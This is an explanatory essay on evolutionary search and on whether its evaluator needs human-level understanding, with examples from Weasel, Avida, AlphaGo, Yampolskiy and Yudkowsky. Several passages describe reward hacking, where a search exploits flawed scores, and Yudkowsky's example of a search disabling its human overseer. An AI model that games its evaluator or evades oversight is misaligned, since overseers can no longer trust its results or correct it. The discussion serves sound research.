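# Must the evaluator of a complex evolved system judge with human-level understanding?

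## How evolutionary search works and what its evaluator does

Evolutionary search looks for good designs by breeding them. A computer makes a batch of candidates, such as programs, melodies or antenna shapes, and scores each one. It discards most of the low scorers, makes slightly altered copies of the rest, and scores those. It repeats this until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. The idea dates from the 1950s, and researchers in the United States and Germany built three separate versions of it in the 1960s (Eiben and Schoenauer, *Evolutionary Computing*, 2002).

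The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates. It can be a formula, a set of tests, a person or another program. The search alters copies at random, so during a run the scores are its only source of information about its goal. This is why people disagree about how much an evaluator has to understand. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that for something as complex as an operating system or a piece of music, the evaluator must understand the candidate about as well as a person does.

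### The loop

In Eiben and Schoenauer's general scheme, the computer starts with random candidates and scores them all. It then picks parents, usually giving higher scorers a better chance, and makes offspring by randomly changing single parents (mutation) and by mixing parts of two (recombination). The computer scores the offspring, lets some of them replace older candidates, and repeats.

The rule that gives each candidate its score is the fitness function. It can be very simple. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, mention a standard exercise in which the candidates are strings of zeros and ones and the fitness is the number of ones, so that 10110 scores 3. Some versions of the loop don't even need a number. In tournament selection the computer draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them, which only requires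 knowing which is better. (This is handy for matters of taste. A listener who could never rate a tune at 7.3 out of 10 can often say which of two tunes they prefer.)

Eiben and Schoenauer point out that the fitness function, which serves as the evaluator, is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm has. They also say that computing it takes 99% of the total computing time in most real-world applications.

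### The Weasel program, one generation at a time

The best-known toy example comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The goal is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 26 capital letters or a space.

The chance of typing all 28 characters correctly at random in one attempt is 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. Wesley Elsberry, in *The “Weasel” Saga*, calculates that a computer making and checking a billion attempts a second would succeed about once every 3.7 × 10²³ years, which is far longer than the universe's age of about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ years.

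Dawkins's program also starts from a random string, but then it breeds. It copies the string many times with occasional random errors, compares every copy with the target, and keeps the copy that matches in the most places. That copy becomes the parent of the next generation. Here is the first generation of his first run, with arrows under the places where the winning child matches the target:

```
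target   METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL
parent   WDLDMNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P
child    WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P
              ^  ^ ^  ^
```

The parent already matches in three places by luck: the N in sixth place, the space in ninth and the T in eleventh. The child differs from it in two places. In fourth place a D has become a T, which gains nothing, because the target has an H there. In fourteenth place a K has become an S, and S is correct. The score goes from 3 to 4 and the child wins. (When Dawkins prints this parent as the start of the run, its fourth letter is missing; the D comes from the full string a few lines earlier in the book.)

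One letter out of 28 doesn't look like much. But the next generation starts from 4 instead of 3, and the gains pile up:

| Generation | Winning phrase | Matches out of 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P | 11 |
| 20 | MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL | 20 |
| 30 | METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL | 24 |
| 40 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL | 27 |
| 43 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL | 28 |

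Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first version of the program took about half an hour, and a rewrite in a faster programming language took 11 seconds.

Progress slows towards the end, and simple arithmetic explains why. When 25 places are wrong, a random change to one character has about a 1 in 30 chance of putting something right. When only one place is wrong, the chance is about 1 in 750. Correct letters can also mutate back into wrong ones, though copies in which this happens tend to lose. (Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, describe the original program as holding each correct letter fixed, like the held wheels of a fruit machine. Dawkins's description contains no such lock.)

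The program works because its evaluator gives credit for partial success. If the score were 1 for the complete phrase and 0 for anything else, every early copy would score 0. The program would then have no basis for keeping one copy over another, and its search would be no better than random typing. An evaluator for this kind of search must therefore rank unfinished and mostly wrong candidates in a useful order, as well as recognise a finished one. In work on language models, *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) likewise treats effective search as depending on two properties of the evaluator, its accuracy and the fineness of its scores.

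The evaluator in Weasel already contains the answer. To count matches, the program has to store METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, so it could have just printed the phrase. Noble and Noble note that more complex versions of Weasel still depend on comparison with the final target. Dawkins himself called his model misleading on this point, since living things do not evolve towards a distant goal. He wanted to show how much faster selection works when it accumulates, and the stored answer does not undermine that. But someone who wants a new operating system has no finished copy to compare candidates with, so the evaluator will have to score something other than resemblance to the answer.

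### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Many AI systems use selection without breeding. In best-of-n sampling, a language model (a program trained to produce text) writes n answers to a question, an evaluator scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the answers as independent samples and the evaluator as any chosen criterion, such as a model trained to predict a reward.

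This is one generation of evolutionary search, stopped before the winner reproduces. Dawkins called this kind of sorting single-step selection and gave a sieve as an example. His Weasel program shows how much is lost by stopping there. A random 28-character string matches the target in about one place on average. The best of a thousand random strings will usually match in five or six places, and the best of a million in eight or nine. Dawkins's run had eleven matches by its tenth generation.

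Language models start from something much better than random typing, so a single round of selection can help a lot, but breeding still adds to it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used GPT-5 to propose ideas for training a small language model and scored each idea by running it. It compared evolutionary search, at 80 ideas a round, with best-of-n on the same total number of ideas. The two performed about equally in the first round, when there were no earlier ideas to breed from, and evolutionary search was clearly ahead from the second round on.

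Best-of-n also shows how much depends on the evaluator. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of n independent answers is correct is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for n = 20. With a perfect evaluator, the user gets a correct answer 64% of the time. An evaluator that picks at random brings this down to 5%, the same as if the model had answered once, and one that prefers a particular kind of wrong answer can do worse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that repeated sampling raises the chance that a correct solution is available but does not by itself ensure that the system selects it.

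Reinforcement learning is another way of pushing a system towards high scores. The system produces an output, an evaluator returns a numerical reward, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the system's internal settings to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more likely and outputs like the badly rewarded ones less likely. Vié and colleagues describe fitness and reward as closely related concepts, with the difference lying in how the search proceeds. A genetic algorithm (the variety of evolutionary search that they review) keeps a population of candidates spread over the possibilities and changes them by mutation and mixing. Much of machine learning instead adjusts a single candidate in whatever direction improves the score fastest.

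This difference matters less than one might expect for what an evaluator has to understand. If the evaluator overrates some kind of output, evolutionary search will breed more of it, best-of-n will select it, and reinforcement learning will train the system to produce it.

### When the score is not quite the thing wanted

A call centre manager wants customers to get their problems solved. That is hard to measure, so she looks at average call length, which the phone system already records. Call length is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing she wants. It is a reasonable proxy, because staff who know the products well do tend to finish calls sooner.

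Then she starts paying bonuses for short calls. Staff hurry people along and transfer difficult callers to other departments, so average call length falls and fewer customers get help. This is an example of Goodhart's law (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises it. Eventually one employee discovers that the quickest way to end a call is to hang up. When a machine similarly gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, AI researchers call it reward hacking.

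The employee who hangs up knows that this is not what the manager meant. Evolutionary search can arrive at the same behaviour without that knowledge or any intention to cheat. If mutation can produce hanging up, and the fitness function rewards shorter calls, then eventually some candidate will hang up, get the best score in its generation and leave the most offspring.

How badly this goes depends partly on how hard the search selects. Each candidate's score is its real worth plus the evaluator's error, so picking the highest score favours candidates the evaluator overrates as well as candidates that are good. If worth and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error. That case is fairly benign, because stronger selection still raises the winner's real worth. In the call centre, the errors can be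 far larger than any real difference in skill, because hanging up can end a call in two seconds and no amount of product knowledge can make a real answer that short. A search through a million candidates will probably find one that exploits its evaluator like this, even though a manager choosing among three employees may well never meet the one who hangs up.

Weasel does not have this problem because its score counts correct letters, which are all Dawkins wanted. A candidate can raise its score only by getting more letters right.

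### Why checking can be easier than making

An evaluator doesn't have to be able to do the job itself. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. He could have divided by each prime number in turn, which succeeds on the twenty-third prime, 83. A quicker method is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, switched to trying primes too late, and missed the problem. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051.

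The gap between the difficulty of finding factors and of checking them grows with the size of the number. According to the lecture slides *Jevons' Number*, the economist William Stanley Jevons thought it unlikely in the 1870s that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. They are 89,681 and 96,079, and anyone can check this with a pencil in a few minutes. The check does not depend on how the factors were found. Pomerance remarks that people who factor large numbers don't need to prove that their method works in general, because a claimed factor is so easy to test.

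An evaluator that can only multiply can reliably judge the output of a factoring method far beyond its own abilities. This works only where a known procedure recognises a correct answer, and small changes to the question can make that procedure insufficient. Adding up the legs of a delivery route is enough to check a driver's claim that it is under 400 kilometres. To check a claim that it is the shortest possible route, one has to rule out all the others. Twenty stops can go in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and nobody knows a quick method that works for every such problem. If a composer claims that a tune is moving, there is no agreed procedure for checking the claim, even in principle.

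Mind Evolution, a system that applies evolutionary search to plans written by a language model, shows the same limit in practice. It beat best-of-n by a wide margin on several planning tasks. Its main limitation, according to *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), is that its designers had kept to problems where a program could evaluate the proposed plans. They hoped to overcome this by using language models as evaluators.

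### What does the scoring in practice

Formulas and rules are the evaluators that take the least computation. Examples are Weasel's count of matching letters and the rules that decide who has won a board game. Other evaluators are tests, which run the candidate and check its output. For example, a programmer gives a sorting program a jumbled list and checks that the list comes out in order.

People can do the scoring themselves. Dawkins's next program, in the same chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker*, drew branching figures that he called biomorphs, and a person chose by eye which one to breed from. This needs no formula, but it is slow. In a run of 43 generations with a hundred copies in each, a person would have to look at 4,300 candidates.

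The newest kind of evaluator is a trained model, a neural network that has learned to score from examples. Reward models, which stand in for human preferences when companies train language models, are of this kind. Trained models can quickly score things that nobody has managed to reduce to a formula, but they may have learned something different from what people wanted.

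## The argument that judging a complex system takes human-level understanding

### Turing's experimenter

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the role of evaluator to a person in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He wanted a machine that could converse well enough to pass for a human adult, and he guessed that it would need up to a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would have needed about fifty years to fill the storage by hand. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead, and then teaching it.

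Nobody would get the child machine right on the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, try to teach it, then build another and see whether it learned better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

He hoped this would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures an advantage slowly, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed that up. A slightly sharper-eyed animal may need many generations to outbreed its rivals, but a person could test its eyesight in an afternoon. The experimenter also doesn't have to make changes at random, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would help.

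Turing thought the teacher judging a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

Turing also noticed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the pupil can't receive more bits of information than there are rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing it, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. The Weasel program's phrase contains about 133 bits (28 characters with 27 possibilities each), so an evaluator that answered only yes or no would have to give at least 133 answers to convey it. Turing proposed also giving the machine orders in some language, so that it wouldn't have to learn everything from rewards and punishments.

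### Yampolskiy's operating system

Yampolskiy's *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) began with an April Fools' joke. In 2016 he announced on social media that Google was laying off programmers because most software would now improve itself by evolution. He then wondered why the joke wasn't true. He looked for cases in which evolutionary search had produced nontrivial software from scratch and without human help, and found none. He counted a program as nontrivial if it would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write.

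His remark about evaluators comes in a passage on computing requirements. He thinks scoring takes a lot of computation and is particularly ill-defined for software. He asks how anyone could formalise a fitness function for something like an operating system without including human users as evaluators. The search might then have to rely on people, who are too slow for it to repeat anything like natural evolution.

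In the journal version of the paper, Yampolskiy adds that the fitness function may be "as complex (or even more complex) as the software we want to evolve", because it has to cover every possible use and pass every unit test (a small automatic check on one part of a program).

It is easy to test whether an operating system copies a file correctly. A programmer can also test less obvious cases once somebody has thought of them, such as the battery dying halfway through an update, or a warning appearing while the user is typing, so that the next keystroke dismisses it. But a new operating system can go wrong in ways that nobody has thought of, and users will often recognise these as faults as soon as they meet them.

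### The argument in steps

Yampolskiy puts his point as a question and doesn't lay it out as premises. Spelled out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. Evolutionary search gets its direction from the evaluator, so it can reliably produce only what the evaluator can tell apart from the alternatives.
2. Whether an operating system is good depends on a great many things, including some that nobody will think of until a candidate gets them wrong.
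3. No formula or set of tests written beforehand covers all of these things, so some bad candidates will score well.
4. A search long enough to produce an operating system will find some of those bad candidates and prefer them to good ones.
5. Only an evaluator with human-level understanding can reject them. This means the ability to tell, as a competent person would, whether an unfamiliar candidate serves its purpose, including for reasons nobody listed beforehand.
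6. So the evaluator must have human-level understanding.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny for an operating system, and even harder to deny for a piece of music. Both are judged by a hard-to-formalise criterion, a standard people can apply to examples but cannot fully write down as a rule.

Step 1 is true of Weasel, where all changes are random. It is less true of Turing's experimenter, who chooses changes that seem likely to help, so knowledge enters the search before scoring. It is also less true of systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which language models write the changes to a program and another program scores the results.

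The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. Step 4 holds only if the search actually finds bad candidates with high scores. Even when a set of tests has gaps, nearly every program that passes it may be fine, and then a modest search will probably do no harm. Step 5 rules out everything short of human-level understanding, but a large collection of narrow tests might be enough. So might a person who looks only at the final candidate, finds a fault, writes a test for it and restarts the search.

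### Why Yampolskiy blames something else

Yampolskiy does not think poor fitness functions explain why nobody evolves software. In the preprint, he considers whether simulated environments are too simple, with too little data and poor fitness functions, but rejects this explanation, arguing that the internet and virtual worlds like Second Life are already very complex. In the journal version, he concedes that the fitness function may be the method's critical weakness, but replies that all programming faces the same difficulty, since human programmers also have to turn a specification into code. He argues that if they and biological evolution can succeed under such constraints, simulated evolution should be able to as well.

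A participant in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a discussion of the paper on the Peaceful Science forum, objected that human intelligence does not rely on evolutionary algorithms, so the success of human programmers is little evidence of what those algorithms can do. This seems right. If the instructions for a calendar don't mention time zones, a programmer can ask about them or remember missing a call because of them. People can work from an incomplete specification because they understand what the software is for. If anything, that supports the argument that the evaluator needs human-level understanding. Biological evolution is the better example for Yampolskiy's purpose, since natural selection produced eyes and brains without understanding anything, although it had no specification to meet.

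His own explanation is partly a lack of computing power. He quotes an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer when he wrote could do about 10¹⁷, so even the low estimate required a computer some 80 trillion times faster. The other part of his explanation is that the space of working programs is very large and discontinuous. In Weasel, a phrase with one wrong letter still has 27 right ones and scores well. In a program, one wrong character can stop it from running, so there may be no path of small improvements for evolutionary search to follow.

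Both parts involve the evaluator. Shulman and Bostrom note that scoring a design for a brain plausibly requires simulating the brain as it develops, learns and thinks, which is why their estimate counts neurons. Much of the computation Yampolskiy refers to therefore goes to evaluation.

The discontinuity also depends partly on the evaluator. A test that runs a program scores it zero even if it is a single bracket away from working, just as all-or-nothing scoring in Weasel would give zero to a near match. A programmer reading the code could see that it was nearly right and score it far higher. An evaluator with that ability would let the search improve gradually in places where a test gives zero until the program works.

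Yampolskiy ends up close to this view. He suggests that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do intellectual work as broadly as people can) to create an intelligent fitness function, which would then allow software to evolve. Such an evaluator would combine a person's understanding with a computer's speed. He therefore expects evolved software to be a product of advanced AI, not a way to reach it. Evolving software could still be worthwhile, even though an AGI could presumably write the operating system itself. Where checking is easier than making, a useful evaluator could arrive well before a machine that can do the whole job.

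One forum participant also objected that the computing estimates ignore how physics and biochemistry constrain what evolution has to search, and that Yampolskiy used Shulman and Bostrom's numbers without their caveats. The second objection is a little unfair, because he does quote their remark that the argument depends crucially on how much computing clever search can save.

Another commenter, who had managed software projects for a living, argued in the forum discussion *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that modern software development already resembles evolution. Teams make small changes, automated tests quickly reject versions that break something, and users' reactions guide what the team does next. Someone else added that software does evolve if we count the people around it as part of its environment. Having those people evaluate the software takes little extra effort, because most of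 them would be using it anyway.

### What it would cost to have people do the scoring

Yampolskiy's favourite example of overselling shows roughly how much computation evolution can take when nobody is using the product for their own reasons. *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017) evolved short programs in a language with only eight instructions. One program, which prints "I love all humans", took 6,057,200 generations. The computer ran them in ten hours, at about 168 generations a second.

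If a person had done the scoring and spent one minute on each generation, it would have taken about 100,950 hours, or 11.5 years without a break. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would have taken about fifty years, which is longer than most careers. A minute per generation is also a low estimate, since each generation contains many candidates. With a hundred candidates per generation and a minute for each, the scoring would have taken about 1,150 years without a break.

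This job doesn't need a person. The computer's evaluator contains the target sentence, as Weasel's does. It compares each character the program prints with the correct one and awards up to 256 points depending on how close they are. The search takes so many generations because the changes are blind. A programmer would get the program right in the first "generation", and a search with better-chosen changes would need far fewer than six million.

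Turing's second reason matters here because well-chosen changes reduce the number of candidates, and the total time for human scoring is that number multiplied by the time spent on each. A thousand candidates would take about 17 hours at a minute each, but a minute is too short to judge an operating system. If someone had to use each one for a full working day, a thousand candidates would take about four years.

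People can also put their understanding into the fitness function once, before the search starts, and let the computer apply it millions of times. Becker and Gottschlich did a lot of this. Their first program, which printed "hi", had junk after the working part, including unmatched brackets. This did not affect the score, because the interpreter (the software that runs the candidates) kept going until it reached the error. For "I love all humans", they added up to 10 points for output of the right length, so that the finished program would print the sentence and nothing else.

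They report that the fitness function grows with the complexity of the target program. One target was a simple menu where the user types 1, 2 or 3 and the program prints a different text for each. To reach this target, they gave candidates a bonus for using more memory locations and a penalty for reusing the same print command. They added the memory bonus to encourage variety among the candidates, not because they wanted a program that used a lot of memory. Thinking of that bonus took someone who understood the problem, but the evaluator then only had to count.

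An operating system is much more complex than this menu, and the paper doesn't show how fast the number of extra rules would grow. But it does show that the understanding in step 5 can belong to the people who write the evaluator, at least when the target is small.

### Yudkowsky's burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related argument about wishes eleven years before Yampolskiy's paper. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. The device has no mind and does not take instructions in English, so its user has to define a function that ranks outcomes, as a fitness function ranks candidates.

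The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He shows the device her photograph and tells it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, an outcome that scores very highly on the function he entered.

So he might forbid explosions, and then she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He might require her to leave the building without the walls collapsing, and without waiting for a rescue worker to carry out her body after the fire. Each patch excludes a disaster that he has thought of and leaves the others. The device even has a regret button, and it avoids futures in which the user presses it. In Yudkowsky's story a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it. (A human overseer is only a safeguard if the search can't get a good score by putting the overseer out of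 action.)

The user wants his mother alive, unhurt and not traumatised. He would also rather not lose the family dog, though he would accept that if necessary. He can't tell in advance which of these preferences will matter, because that depends on which outcome the device produces. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the same standards as the person making the wish.

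This goes further than anything Yampolskiy says about operating systems. It also depends on the power of the device, which can bring about any physically possible outcome that isn't too improbable. Yudkowsky makes an exception at the start for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

A designer can use that exception by limiting what candidates can do. Becker and Gottschlich stopped any candidate that exceeded a set number of instructions. They also ran candidates inside a sealed interpreter, where they could not damage the computer's files, so the evaluator did not have to check for deleted files. Limiting a product this way is much harder if it must eventually manage someone's files outside the sandbox.

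### Barnett's reply and the difference between knowing and caring

A wish, such as getting one's mother out of a building, can be specified without a list of patches to rule out bad outcomes. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, which could follow people's directions and stay within moral constraints fairly well. If someone had asked it whether blowing up the building was an acceptable way to get the mother out, it would have answered no, and nobody had to program that answer in. Barnett argued that a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person is therefore easier to obtain than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested.

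Barnett's reply leaves much of the human-understanding argument undisputed. Barnett grants that the evaluator needs something like a person's grasp of what matters, but claims that language models already have a good deal of it. If Barnett is right, one can already buy an evaluator with broad understanding, and Yampolskiy did not have to wait for AGI.

Yudkowsky's side answers that knowing human values is different from being moved by them. A con artist, for example, may understand perfectly well what his victims want. In a preface from May 2024, Yudkowsky writes that his essay was about how much one would have to get a superintelligent machine to want, and never about what it could fail to understand. Barnett had anticipated this answer, and his post opens with a warning that he is not accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs wouldn't understand human values. In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's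 Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour is genuine.

The distinction matters less for an evaluator than for a machine that acts on its own. An evaluator has to give low scores to outcomes in which the mother dies, but it doesn't have to care about her. Even the con artist could score those outcomes correctly if he reported honestly. The scores need to match what the model knows, and to keep matching it when a search is producing the candidates.

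That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose an evaluator correctly judges 99% of good candidates and 99% of bad ones, and a search gives it a million candidates, of which 100 are good. It will approve 99 good candidates and 9,999 bad ones (1% of 999,900). About 99% of the approved candidates are then bad, even though the evaluator would score 99% on a test with equal numbers of good and bad examples. So GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary moral questions are good evidence that it understands those questions, but weaker evidence about how well it would do as the only judge of a long search.

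### Three readings of "must"

People who say that the evaluator *must* understand a complex system can mean different things, and a counterexample to one version of the claim may not refute another.

| Human-level understanding is necessary… | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| for any complex system | a good complex system from a search whose evaluator understood very little |
| only where the criterion is hard to formalise | good music from a search that scored tunes with a simple formula |
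| only where the criterion is hard to formalise and strong optimisation relies on the evaluator alone | the same good music after a very long search, with nobody choosing or checking tunes along the way |

The version about any complex system is the easiest to attack, because complex things are often easy to judge and simple things hard. For example, even a very complicated factoring method gives answers that are easy to check, while there is no formula for whether a simple eight-note melody is any good.

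Limiting the claim to hard-to-formalise criteria avoids that problem, but the claim still seems too strong if the search is weak. A musician who asks a program for three tunes and uses the best one doesn't need the program to understand music, because the musician still judges every tune that a crude formula accepts.

The version about strong optimisation also deals with this. On this version, a crude evaluator is dangerous when the search is long and nobody else can catch the mistakes. This is the most defensible of the three versions and fits Yudkowsky's story best, but it is also the most limited claim. Someone who wants to evolve an operating system could accept it entirely and search less hard, or have people inspect the results, without building an evaluator that understands operating systems.

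### Four questions for every case

To find out which version holds up, it helps to ask the same four questions about every case:

- What standard did people want the candidates to meet?
- What could the evaluator actually tell about a candidate?
- How did the evaluator fail, if it did?
- Where did human understanding enter?

Becker and Gottschlich's standard was a program that prints "I love all humans" and nothing more. The evaluator measured how close each printed character was to the right one and whether the output had the right length. It succeeded at this, although the evaluator for "hi" did not detect a good deal of junk in the code. The two researchers applied human understanding before the search began, when they picked the sentence, wrote the scoring rule and added the points for length.

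The last question is the easiest to get wrong, because a search can run unattended for days and still depend on a person who spent a month writing the tests or who discarded nine of its ten results afterwards.

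## Evaluators that understand nothing: natural selection, digital organisms and the rules of Go

A complex system can evolve without an evaluator that has human-level understanding, as human beings did. The human brain is more complex than any operating system, and natural selection produced it with no scoring except that animals with more offspring passed on more copies of their genes.

A slightly sharper eye spreads because the animals that have it are slightly less likely to starve or get eaten before they breed, not because anything scrutinises it. This is easy to forget because people often describe natural selection as if it were a careful judge. *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that Darwin himself habitually treats it as an intelligent agent in *On the Origin of Species*, "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation.

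### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva builds to get food out of water. Both have features that exist for good reasons, and the reasons are very similar. The people who make lobster traps know most of these reasons and can explain them to an apprentice. The reasons for the sieve aren't represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process that selected its ancestors.

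Dennett took his title from a critic of Darwin, who complained in 1868 that the theory replaced absolute wisdom with absolute ignorance. Dennett thinks this description is fair and the theory is true. He sees the same idea in Turing's work. Before there were computing machines, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do their calculations without knowing what arithmetic was. Dennett calls such abilities "competence without comprehension".

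Dennett says that researchers have measured the eagle's eyesight and the owl's hearing by ordinary engineering standards, and that both do very well. This is his reply to the objection that eyes only look well designed to us because we have nothing better to compare them with. So selection for offspring produced organs that are also good by engineering standards, which played no direct part in the selection.

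He thinks comprehension itself comes from parts that have none. Our cells contain trillions of proteins that copy, proofread and cut without understanding what they do, and he sees no reason why comprehension should be the one ability that can't be built this way. He still distinguishes human designers from natural selection. A termite castle can look much like Gaudí's Sagrada Família, but only the church had an architect who planned it. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this merely replaces a far-sighted God with a far-sighted architect. If the objection is right, even human design depends less on foresight than it seems to.

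The existence of brains refutes the claim that every complex system needs an evaluator with human-level understanding. But no one set out to produce a brain. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes natural selection, which has no target, from the artificial selection of a horse breeder who wants faster horses. Most lineages never came near human intelligence, but this doesn't count as a failure because natural selection had no target to miss. Someone who wants an operating system does have a target, like the horse breeder, and can't accept whatever happens to survive.

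### Digital organisms and their stepping stones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether blind selection could reach a target they had chosen. They used Avida, a software world of small computer programs that copy themselves. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and copying errors supply the mutations. The world holds 3,600 programs, and each new copy replaces an existing program, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to take over.

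The team wrote the first program by hand. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. It could not calculate anything. If one of its descendants read two 32-digit strings of ones and zeros and output the correct result of a logic function, Avida gave that descendant more processor time, so it could copy itself faster.

The hardest of these functions was EQU, short for "equals". Its output has a 1 wherever the two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program earned the reward only if all 32 digits were right. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs had to build every other logic function from it. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs.

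Harder functions earned larger rewards. Functions that need one NAND operation doubled a program's speed, those that need two multiplied it by 4, and so on up to 32 for EQU. The rewards for different functions were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine would get about 33.6 million times the processor time of an equally long program that performed none.

The team then varied which functions earned a reward:

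| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more programs than the populations with all nine rewards. Their programs were shorter and bred faster, so on average they tested about 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million. No single mutation of the first program could produce even the simplest function, and EQU needed at least 16. Programs that were halfway to EQU received no extra reward, just as near misses receive none in an all-or-nothing version of Weasel.

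Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, which seems a fair answer to doubts about evolution. In O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), a magazine feature on Avida, Lenski says that complex features can evolve provided the environment favours some of the intermediate forms. The experimenters had to arrange this condition in Avida, though it held in nature without anyone's intervention.

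The experimenters had to know what kind of smaller task would help EQU evolve, but not which ones would help or in what order. They rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs, apart from one that simply repeats its input, and set each reward by counting NAND operations, without working out a route to EQU. No particular stepping stone turned out to be necessary, since each of the eight simpler functions was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 first EQU programs.

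You could also list smaller tasks for an operating system, such as displaying a letter or saving a file, but there is no complete family of them to reward, and no simple count shows how hard each one is. EQU is also a small target. The team wrote a program for it by hand in 19 instructions, so the experiment is much better evidence about stepping stones than about evolving large software.

The biologist Francisco Ayala objects more generally, telling O'Neill that computers only give you what you put in. The team put in the rewards but not the solutions. The first EQU programs in the 23 populations ranged from 49 to 356 instructions and computed EQU in many different ways.

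In the population that the team studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutated step from the first program. The previous step had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried this damage. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. An expert grading each mutation as it appeared would have rejected this one. Avida's own scoring also penalized it, and it survived only because Avida's selection sometimes lets a poor program leave offspring.

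Microsoft was once interested in Avida for reasons close to Yampolskiy's. According to O'Neill, the company feared that within 20 to 50 years programs would grow so large that they would have too many errors to be usable, and it wanted to know whether software could evolve instead. Chris Adami, who led the development of Avida, liked to describe the human genome as three billion lines of code whose bugs don't cause a crash. His team spent a year studying what makes a programming language suitable for evolution. Then Microsoft turned to more applied work, and Adami went back to basic questions about evolution.

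### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Working out who has won takes far less skill than playing well, so the rules are a good evaluator for a machine that learns by playing.

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then improved by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from the results of games against itself. A single result doesn't show which moves were good, but over many games the system trains a neural network to predict the winner from the position on the board. The finished network judges Go positions very well, even though the evaluator it learned from could only determine who won.

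In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, on the 37th move of the second game. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the move with a large part in the win.

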